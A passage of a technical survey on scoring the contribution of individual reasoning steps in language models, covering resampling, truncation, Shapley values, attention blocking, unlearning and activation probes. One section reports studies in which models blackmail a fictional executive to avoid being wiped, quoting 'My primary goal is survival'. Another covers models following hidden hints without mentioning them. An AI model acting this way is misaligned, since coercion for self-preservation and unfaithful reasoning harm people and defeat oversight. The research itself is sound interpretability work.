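But the filter may also make calculations look less important than they are. "12 + 13 = 26" differs from "12 + 13 = 25" by one digit, so an embedding model may well rate the two as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the replacement that changes the answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations produced fewer "different" replacements than plans did. They take this as a sign that the earlier text leaves little choice about what to write. That is probably true in most cases, but their data can't rule out that the filter discarded calculations with different results.

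Calculations rank higher in a study that didn't use a similarity filter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* sampled 50 rollouts after every step and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer. This method also doesn't require a known correct answer. In the main test, fewer than 2% of steps clearly changed that chance by 10 percentage points or more. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and ended correctly, calculations and uncertainty management were the kinds of step most likely to cause such a change. This model is much smaller than the other two, and smaller models are more likely to get a calculation wrong.

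The ranking may also depend on the subject. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 ambiguous criminal cases in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the defendant guilty about as often as innocent. The most important sentences mostly recalled facts of the case. The project took five days, and the traces contained so many of these sentences that some would rank highly by chance. Still, I would not assume that the result for plans holds outside mathematics without a separate test.

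### Steps whose benefit appears later

The clearest case for resampling is a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first multiplies five by four and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal and find how many bits that value needs. The model then computes 419,430, places it between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19 bits in sentence 41. This conflicts with its earlier answer, so it checks its arithmetic and eventually traces the discrepancy to leading zeros.

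Forced answering misses the role of sentence 13. At that point the trace contains an argument for 20 and only a proposal to try something else, so a model that must answer immediately has no way to get 19. The later sentences that carry out the proposal presumably get the credit.

Reading the trace might not have helped either. Sentence 12 contains the point the model had missed, that a leading zero might affect the count, but the success rate was still falling there. Bogdan and Macar warn in a summary of the work that judging importance by eye will often miss the sentences that matter most.

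Sentence 13 is a preparatory step, meaning it helps only because later steps build on it. Any score that requires an immediate answer tends to undervalue such steps. This includes the true-answer gain, because its predictor receives the plan but not the calculation that follows. Rollouts avoid this problem by letting the model finish the calculation before answering.

Resampling can also show how a step affects later steps. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much more likely a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, becomes when the earlier sentence is present than when a different one replaces it. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in the page numbers of a 488-page book, the model finds a difference of 89 and then remarks that this seems large. The remark raises the probability of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points each. The final answer was still wrong,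 as the model had missed one 4 in the units place and the true difference is 90. A step can therefore have a large effect on the rest of the trace without improving the answer.

Resampling can give scores between pairs of steps, as the book example shows, although *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* objects that it gives none. These scores include indirect effects through every sentence in between. Bogdan and colleagues use the model's attention to separate out the direct effects.

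### When removed content comes back

After we replace a sentence, the model may still produce the same content later in the trace. Suppose we replace "12 + 13 = 25" with "Let me write down the values first", and the model then writes down the values and adds them. The answer doesn't change, so the sum gets a score close to zero, even if the model needed it to answer.

*Thought Branches* deals with this by intervening repeatedly. After each resampling, a program searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the one removed. If the similarity is above a threshold, the model resamples from that place, and the search begins again. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. The paper then computes a second version of counterfactual importance, using only traces in which the content never returns:

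$$\text{importance}^{++}(S) = D\big(\,p(A' \mid \text{no later } T_j \approx S)\ \|\ p(A \mid S)\,\big)$$

Here *T*ⱼ stands for every sentence from the replacement onwards.

The main test used a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers took 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and asked which sentences had led to it.

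Many of these traces contain statements that look like the motive, such as "My primary goal is survival". These statements had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance in the second version was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The original measure had given all categories fairly similar scores, so removing the repeats changed the result.

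This is good evidence that the model did not need to write those sentences to blackmail Kyle, but much weaker evidence about its motive. After a statement about survival is deleted, the model can still read about the wipe in the emails, and its instructions still tell it to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. *Thought Branches* calls the result a null finding and says it does not settle whether models act to preserve themselves.

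The scores are also suspiciously small. If two sets of 100 rollouts come from the same distribution over two outcomes, sampling error alone will make them differ by about 0.01 nats on average, unless nearly every rollout ends the same way. Either nearly all the rollouts here did end the same way, which would leave little variation for any sentence to influence, or the estimates were smoothed.

The high score for plans has a different weakness. A trace with no sentence resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat to him. Keeping only such traces is close to selecting by outcome, so plans would have scored highly almost regardless of their role.

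### Inserted sentences

Researchers often test a reasoning trace by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. *Thought Branches* compared such sentences with ones the model produced at the same point. The inserted sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns, alternatives or similar reasons to reconsider. Some were handwritten, others came from a different model or a different trace, and the rest came from resampling the model at that point until it wrote something with the intended meaning.

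In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences from outside the trace changed the final decision very little on average. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The table shows how the model responded in the text immediately around the insertion. It could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it without changing its plan (not shown), or change its plan.

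| Setting | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Changed plan, handwritten | Changed plan, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often, so most of the difference in final decisions must have arisen later. The model may have returned to its original plan more often after a handwritten sentence.

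On mathematics problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. The paper suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on their context. The advantage that resampled text has in decision-making may not hold for other tasks.

Part of that advantage may also come from relevance. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the claim just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow any claim. A handwritten sentence that addressed the specific claim might do better.

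### Hints that the model never mentions

Models sometimes follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in the trace. To see where such a hint has its effect, *Thought Branches* used 40 multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. Each hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, the researchers picked one trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace's first sentence, its first two, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers at each length.

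The share of hinted answers rose gradually in most traces, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less often. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to backtrack.

Some rise was inevitable because every chosen trace ended in the hinted answer, but the rise was informative because it was gradual. But a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show the same curve, and the experiment did not include such traces for comparison.

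*Legibility is Not Interpretability* left a hint in the prompt and got a different result. On 100 questions about who was at fault in a personal dispute, 58% of traces without a hint contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 15% of traces with a hint. In the published example, the model was almost certain to give its final answer from the first step onwards.

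These results are compatible. While the hint is present, it can determine the answer by itself, so the steps have no further effect. Once it is removed, it can affect the answer only through any bias it left in the reasoning text. The importance of a step can therefore depend on whether the rest of the prompt would have produced the same answer without it.

Gradual influence is also very hard to measure one step at a time. If 50 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by one percentage point, together they raise it by 50 points. With 100 rollouts from just before a sentence, 100 from just after it, and a probability near one half, the standard error of each difference is about 7 points. All 50 sentences would look unimportant, or would appear to matter only because of sampling noise.

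### Thresholds, replacements and sampling noise

The similarity threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in the experiment, not a natural boundary between same and different meanings. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, and would even if the model only ever paraphrased itself. *Thought Branches* also uses a median, but with another embedding model, so its scores are not directly comparable. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined nine real uses of cosine thresholds in other software and found values from 0.30 to 0.95.

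For the base-16 trace, Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two proposes converting the number to decimal first, which is sentence 13's plan in different words. If the filter counts it as different, sentence 13 gets too little credit.

Even with a perfect filter, a step's score would depend on the replacements, because it compares the step with whatever the model writes instead. In the bracket example, the plan scored 1.08 bits because the alternatives were mostly wrong plans. If they had been harmless remarks followed by the right plan, the same sentence would have scored almost zero. A rare replacement can also be a sign that the rollout was unusual from the start.

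Bogdan and colleagues caution that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. It also tends to be too high. For a step with no effect at all, the average estimated divergence is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

where *K* is the number of possible answers, *n* is the number of different replacements and *m* is the number of rollouts that contain the step. With five answers and 100 rollouts on each side, this is 0.04 nats. With only ten different replacements, it is 0.22. The error is largest for steps that the model would nearly always write, such as calculations, so it can't explain why they ranked low.

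*Legibility is Not Interpretability* partly addresses noise by treating the chance of the final answer as flat stretches separated by jumps, and pooling the rollouts within each stretch. Testing every step separately had produced many false alarms. Pooling works well for sudden changes but is less suited to an influence that builds up slowly.

The same paper objects to the divergence itself, because a step that shifts probability from one wrong answer to another gets a high score even if the probability of the trace's own answer stays the same. This is a fault if the aim is to explain that answer, but it is the right behavior if the aim is to find every effect a step has.

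### Settled answers and the cost of rollouts

Like changes in step value, counterfactual importance is zero for every step if the model always reaches the same answer, so Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model sometimes failed. Such problems may be a minority. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with long reasoning switched on were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onwards. Which problems are informative also changes as models improve.

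A trace can also contain two routes to an answer, either of which is enough to reach it. Suppose a model works out 2 × 25 = 50 and then checks the result by adding 24 and 26. If it would have used either calculation to correct a mistake in the other, replacing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero. Repeated resampling doesn't help, because the search for returning content won't count "24 + 26" as a return of "2 × 25". Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't yet handle independent sufficient causes.

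The method takes too much compute for routine use. A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. If the rollouts average half the length of a 4,200-token trace, scoring that one trace takes about 30 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per response, but their responses were much shorter.

Scoring *kinds* of sentence takes much less compute than scoring individual sentences. In another *Thought Branches* experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, took only one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. On one résumé, remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points. On another, remarks that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.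 The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" in 99% of cases, but its own effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the answer. These averages describe how a type of sentence usually affects this model's decisions, but a particular sentence in a trace may have a different effect.

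## Deleting, corrupting or suppressing a step

Changing one step, leaving most of the other text alone and looking at the answer takes far less compute than resampling. But the model may then answer from text it would never have written, and the remaining text may still contain the step's result.

### Cutting a trace short or inserting a mistake

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two tests that many later methods build on. Their 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, with reasoning traces that averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they made the model answer after each sentence of the trace. In the mistake test, they kept the trace up to a chosen sentence, replaced that sentence with a faulty version written by another model, and had the original model write the rest.

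The table gives results for four of the datasets. The first two columns show roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions in the trace.

| Dataset | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
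| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without it. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a trace can strongly affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

Inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncating the trace did on all eight datasets. One likely reason is that a model can follow a false statement even if it did not need the true one. For example, it may be able to add 12 and 13 by itself and still accept 26 when the trace gives that sum. Another likely reason is that the model resampled the rest of the trace, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake.

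Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, made smaller edits, changing a single number in a trace by up to 3 and having the model rewrite everything after it. On grade-school problems it had originally solved, GPT-4 still reached the right answer after 68% of the edits, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did almost as well (65%) on problems it could not solve without a trace, so not needing the trace does not fully explain its recovery.

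A reader of Gao's post suggested that the model treats the wrong number as a typo and continues with the number it expected. If so, a step the model needs can appear to have no effect. More capable models are probably better at correcting such errors, which would make their steps look less important.

### Testing a step with damaged support

To prevent repairs in later text, one can make the model answer immediately after the changed step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed. They call the result the True-Thinking Score:

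$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(y \mid C, s) - p(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|p(y \mid C', s) - p(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here *y* is the answer the model gives after its full trace, *C* is the original text before step *s*, and *C*′ is the same text with altered numbers. The altered step *s*′ is *s* with random amounts between 1 and 3 added to or subtracted from its numbers. A step that contains no numbers is deleted instead. The question stays the same throughout.

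Suppose the model has solved z = 2(u + v), with u = 12 and v = 13, and then writes "Check: 24 + 26 = 50". The table gives invented probabilities for the answer 50.

| Earlier steps | With the check | With the check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Numbers altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.26. The check looks useless when the earlier steps are intact, because those steps already give the answer, but the model relies on it when they are wrong. The score would be close to zero if the model ignored the check in both cases.

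Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B and over 30% from the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations.

The word "decorative" is too strong for what the score measures. Like other scores based on forced answers, this one undervalues preparatory steps, so an early calculation can count as decorative even if every later step depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

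Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. This is not surprising, since some of the highest-scoring steps presumably state the result. A more useful experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own pruned traces. Its traces on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%. Training on traces the model had written concisely gave a similar length, 496 tokens, but only 79% accuracy. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732, so the traces became a third shorter. It is hard to know how much the score contributed without a model trained on randomly pruned traces.

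### Removing one sentence or keeping only one

Many commercial models do not reveal their answer probabilities. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use only the answers. Their necessity test deletes one sentence, keeps all the others, including the later ones, and checks whether the answer changes. Their sufficiency test keeps one sentence, deletes all the others and checks whether the answer stays the same. If Nec and Suf are the shares of sentences that pass each test, the overall score is

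$$\mathrm{SLRC} = \mathrm{Nec} \times (1 - \mathrm{Suf})$$

A high score means that most sentences are needed and few are enough by themselves. Testing a model on one task costs about one or two dollars. The table shows five of the sixteen models, on film-review sentiment and grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Necessary, sentiment | Sufficient, sentiment | Necessary, mathematics | Sufficient, mathematics |
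|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 use their steps because reinforcement learning trained them to reason, while most other models write steps that they don't use.

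The sentiment results for o4-mini make this hard to accept. With only two possible answers, "positive" and "negative", a model that guessed after reading one sentence should match its earlier answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Many responses probably contained no readable label and were counted as changed answers. The same fault would also raise the necessity score and could affect the mathematics results.

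Kimi-K2.5 also scored far below chance when it had to answer without a trace, getting 0% on sentiment. A model that knew nothing about the reviews would still get about half of them right if it gave readable labels. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and took the repeated failure as proof that the model cannot work without reasoning, but the failure could also come from unreadable labels.

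The low necessity scores are easier to believe but do not show that the steps were useless. As with masking, the remaining sentences may contain the deleted result, and the model may detect the gap. The proof that the necessity score measures a causal effect assumes that the model responds to the shortened text as it would to a genuine trace.

### Redundant steps and Shapley values

A low necessity score can also mean that two steps do the same job. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. They argue that deleting one step can disrupt at most one of a trace's *k* independent routes to the answer, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. Necessity is 0.001 for GPT-5.4 on sentiment, and they infer that the trace would need at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and with just two, deleting any single step would leave the answer unchanged.

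Suppose a trace contains two steps, A and B, and either one is enough for the model to reach the answer.

| Steps in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Single deletions give both steps a score of zero, although together they raise accuracy by 0.7.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the steps one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. When A comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. When it comes second, it adds nothing. Its average gain is 0.35, and the same is true of B. In general, for a set *N* of *n* steps, the Shapley value of step *i* is

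$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the model's accuracy, or its probability for an answer, when the trace contains only the steps in *S*. The values always add up to the difference between the full trace and no trace.

Gao used Shapley values because a model may compare several copies of a number and use the most common one. If three copies agree, changing one has little effect, but each should get a third of the credit. Gao replaced different combinations of numbers with underscores to estimate which numbers influenced which later ones. On one example, the influence was more spread out in GPT-4 than in two older models. One example is little evidence, but if the pattern is general, changing one number at a time will miss more of the influence as models improve.

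Shapley values let steps join a set in any order, but the steps in each set keep their original order in the text. A commenter's objection to the method, that order matters in text, is therefore partly mistaken. However, many of the sets contain conclusions without the steps that lead to them, and a model would rarely write such text. Shapley values also give "so the sum is 25" as much credit as the calculation it repeats if either sentence alone is enough. That is reasonable for explaining which information in the text is available to the model, but less so for finding where the calculation took place.

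The cost is the main obstacle. Exact values require testing every subset of steps, which is over a billion subsets for 30 steps and about 2 × 10⁴³ for a trace of 144 sentences. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, give an error bound for this estimate. With *M* random orders, and contributions between −1 and 1, all *n* estimates are within

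$$b = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2M}}$$

of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.1 for 144 sentences with 95% confidence, one would need about 1,730 orders, or roughly 250,000 tests of partial traces. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may do in practice, but few single sentences have a Shapley value as large as 0.1 in a long trace.

Li, Zhao and Huai apply the method to training data rather than to the steps of a new trace. They look for the training examples, and the reasoning steps within them, that let a model produce a correct answer supported by valid reasoning. Testing a subset requires training a model on it, so they first choose the most influential examples and score only the steps in those.

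### Measuring effects on later sentences

A step can matter to the next step even when deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tests for this by deleting one unit of the question or trace, keeping all the other text fixed, and measuring the model's probability for each later unit. If "12 + 13 = 25" is deleted, "2 × 25 = 50" should become less probable, even if the final answer does not. The scores can therefore show that the answer depended on the doubling, which depended on the sum.

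The method fits a linear equation for each unit *t* of the output:

$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,x_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,y_\tau$$

Here ℓₜ is the average log-probability per token of unit *t*. Each *x* or *y* is 1 if its unit of the question or earlier output is present, and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores. If the method deletes only one unit at a time, each coefficient is the fall in ℓₜ when that unit is missing.

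One pass through the model shows how deleting a unit affects all the later units. A 10-sentence question with a 100-step trace therefore takes 111 passes, one for each of the 110 deletions and one for the original text. The model does not have to generate any text.

The test of AttriCoT's scores was to delete the earlier units ranked most important for a later unit, up to a fifth of all earlier units, and measure how far the later unit's log-probability fell. On grade-school mathematics, the fall was 3% to 19% larger with AttriCoT's rankings than with the best version of the closest competing method, across all four models. AttriCoT's rankings also did far better than rankings made by prompting a language model. The results on four other datasets were similar, apart from one narrow loss on logic puzzles.

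This test favors AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that the method uses to compute its scores. It shows that single deletions predict the effects of larger ones fairly well, but not whether the model could have continued differently. The model generated the later text with the deleted unit in its context, so that text may become less probable after the deletion just because the model would now phrase the same idea another way.

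Redundancy is a problem here too, because with only single deletions, the two redundant steps in the earlier table would both get a coefficient of zero. Fitting a linear equation to all four rows would give each 0.35, the same as their Shapley values. A variant of AttriCoT adds deletions of two units at once, but it doubles the number of passes and improves the results only slightly. One reason may be that it picks pairs at random. Among 110 units there are 5,995 pairs, so 110 random pairs have less than a 2% chance of including a particular redundant pair.

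### Following and blocking attention

The other way to stop a model from using a step is to change its internal computation instead of the text. A model uses information from earlier tokens through attention heads, components that each spread a total weight of 1 over the text so far. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate this weight on a few sentences. For every head in their 14-billion-parameter model, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the rest.

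The heads with the highest kurtosis are called "receiver heads". The same heads tended to score highly on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between their scores on the two halves of the problem set. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. Switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads.

This agrees with the high ranking of plans under resampling, but the evidence for individual sentences is weak. The 16 strongest receiver heads correlated with one another only somewhat more than randomly chosen heads did (0.60 against 0.45). The attention a sentence received had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. Attention also depends on a sentence's position in the trace, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, and a head can attend to a sentence without using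 its content.

Their suppression experiment tests whether a sentence has a causal effect on later ones. They block attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and leave the later text unchanged. For each later token, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these values over each later sentence, which gives a score for each pair of blocked and later sentences.

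In the trace about the base-16 number, the model decides in sentence 12 to recheck its answer of 20 bits, notices the conflict with 19 in sentence 43, and finds the cause in sentence 66. The scores link sentence 12 to both later sentences. They also link the decimal value in sentence 32 to the sentences that later verify it. These links make sense to a reader, but Bogdan and colleagues chose the trace as a case study, so it cannot show how often the method finds sensible links.

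Across the 20 traces, the suppression scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling scores for the same sentence pairs. The average rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since suppression measures only direct effects and the resampling scores are noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, which is good evidence that the two sets of scores are related. But with correlations this low, the two methods will often rank different sentences as the most important.

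Blocking attention to a sentence has the same weakness as deleting it, because later sentences can still supply its result. The model was also never trained with sentences blocked, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar condition rather than from losing the sentence's content.

Zhao and colleagues changed how much a model uses a step without blocking it. They averaged the model's activations over steps with very high True-Thinking Scores and over steps with a score of zero, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to a step's activations roughly tripled the attention the step received. When they added it to an altered step that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had ignored, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases on one competition set, compared with 4% for a random direction of the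 same size.

This is fairly strong evidence that high and low scores reflect a real difference in how the model uses a step. The reverse test, an attempt to make the model ignore a harmful step, is less convincing. For one model on AIME, the reversed direction restored the right answer in 91% of cases, but a random direction did so in 77%. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer.

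### Unlearning a step

Li and colleagues designed interventional step credit to avoid two of the problems with editing text: later text can compensate for a change, and remaining steps can leak the result. For each step, they make a copy of the model and train it to be less likely to write that step after the original prefix. An extra penalty keeps the copy's behavior on other traces close to the original. They then give both models the prefix *before* the step and compare their confidence in one answer:

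$$c_t = \big|\,\ell(a \mid h_{t-1}) - \ell'(a \mid h_{t-1})\,\big|$$

Here *a* is the answer the original model gives when made to answer at that point, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the average log-probabilities per token of *a* before and after unlearning. Suppose the trace so far is "Add first, then double" and the original model answers 50, with an average log-probability of −0.2. If unlearning the step "12 + 13 = 25" lowers that average to −1.4, the step's score is 1.2.

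The measurement uses only the text before the step, so later text can neither leak the step's content nor compensate for its absence. But the method makes the strong assumption that the model has already anticipated the step, and the reasoning after it, when it answers from the earlier text. This is plausible for adding 12 and 13, but much less plausible for a long calculation whose result the model cannot produce without writing it out. The answer before such a step may be a guess that does not depend on the step, even if the final answer does. The score also ignores the direction of a step's effect, so a harmful step can score as high as a useful one.

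In the pruning comparison with step entropy described earlier, Li and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces produced by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Their score also generally preserved accuracy better than one based on attention, most clearly after heavy deletion. Each trace counts for two percentage points, so small gaps mean little. Step entropy is also a weak baseline, since it did no better than random choice at equal length.

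They also checked whether unlearning a high-scoring step changes the model's answers as well as its confidence. They picked one high-scoring and one low-scoring step from each of 100 traces. For each step, they sampled four completions from the original model and four from the altered copy, and compared both sets with four further completions from the original so that they could subtract the rate at which answers change by chance. The remaining rate was much higher for high-scoring steps in both the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. This shows that the changes in confidence are large enough to affect answers. It is not independent evidence of importance, because the same unlearning procedure produced both the scores and the changed answers.

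A step might score highly only because unlearning it did more general damage to the model. To check this, Li and colleagues tested the altered models on 25 unrelated problems that the original model had solved in all four attempts. Accuracy was similar whether the model had unlearned a high-scoring or a low-scoring step, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference in scores. The test does not rule out narrower damage, because a model that has unlearned "12 + 13 = 25" may have become worse at similar sums, and unrelated problems might not reveal that.

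Training a separate copy for every step is too slow for routine use. Li and colleagues scored 1,000 correct traces this way, labelled the top 40% of steps as important, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. They then used its predictions in reinforcement learning, giving less reinforcement to unimportant steps in correct traces and protecting important ones from the length penalty. Average response length fell by up to 62%, and average accuracy rose by up to 8.4 percentage points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method also produced shorter responses and higher accuracy, on average, than an earlier method that used the same kind of reward without step scores. This suggests the predictions were useful, although a comparison with randomly chosen labels would be a better test.

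### Predicting importance from activations

A less compute-intensive option is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict which steps a more intensive method would identify as important. The probe's accuracy is limited by the quality of its training labels.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gets its labels by deleting steps. It uses mathematics problems that five models solved with a trace but usually failed without one. It first removes steps that state the answer and keeps only the part of the trace needed to reach the answer. It then deletes more steps, starting with the least influential, as long as at least four of five forced answers are correct and the model assigns the remaining text a high enough probability. The probability condition partly addresses the objection about unnatural inputs.

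On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and dataset. Deleting steps in random order left only slightly more, between 22% and 33%, so many different subsets seem to be sufficient. If two steps are redundant with each other, the procedure can delete whichever it tries first and then has to keep the other, so a deleted step is not necessarily less useful than one that remained.

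Probes trained on these labels were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model read each step without the question and the earlier steps. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the study left out intermediate cases, the steps that survived the first round of deletion but not the second. The method also ranks steps by an internal signal, which could favor a probe that reads the model's internals, though the paper includes a control with other labels.

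Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text alone, was right at most 60% of the time. The paper concludes that importance shows up in activations but not in the text. The comparison is uneven, since the probes were trained on thousands of labels that Gemini didn't have. A small language model trained on the same labels did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

However, the study also found that probes on one model's activations could predict another model's labels with high accuracy. The probed model had only read the other model's text, so the text must contain the relevant information. That information is apparently hard to extract without a good internal representation of the whole problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* trained models to find important steps from text, and they did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones. This shows the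 limits of those models, but it doesn't prove that no reader could do better.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) instead trains its probes on importance scores from resampling, and reports that the probes identify important sentences with "reliable accuracy". This would replace hundreds of rollouts per prompt with a single reading of the activations. The paper also argues that the resampling scores probably reflect the model's real computation rather than a quirk of the measurement, because they can be predicted from activations. That does not follow, since a probe can also learn to predict a quirk. For example, resampling scores tend to be too high when the model generates few different replacements for a sentence, and the activations may well encode how many alternatives were available.

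Probes can also predict whether a model has settled on an answer, which is related to a step's importance but easier to define. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step. They found that a model often moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer within one step, well before the trace ends. Their probes detect which stage the model has reached, and stopping once the answer had settled shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. These probes are useful for deciding when to stop, but they cannot show how much each earlier step contributed. The step at which the answer settles may only complete a calculation that an earlier plan made inevitable.

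## Testing a contribution score before relying on it

Nobody knows the true contribution of each step in a real trace, so researchers test a score indirectly, by checking what else should be true if the score is right. If the score is supposed to measure correctness, the low-scoring steps should be the ones that competent people mark as wrong. If it is supposed to measure usefulness, the high-scoring steps should be the ones that raise the success rate in rollouts that weren't used to compute it. If it is supposed to measure causal effect, changing a high-scoring step should change the model's answers more than changing a low-scoring one. If it is supposed to measure necessity, the model should do worse when it has to write the rest of the trace without a high-scoring step.

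A score can pass one of these tests and fail another, so human labels can't validate a causal score and interventions can't validate a measure of correctness. In the problem z = 2(u + v), the sums "12 + 13 = 25" and "12 + 13 = 26" each moved the answer distribution by 0.53 bits. A perfect measure of causal effect would score them equally and so fail a test against human labels. By contrast, a perfect measure of correctness would score them differently, but it would also give a high score to the remark that 13 is prime, which had no effect on the answer.

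### Tests against human labels

ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a model can find errors. For each of 3,400 solutions, the model must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its result is

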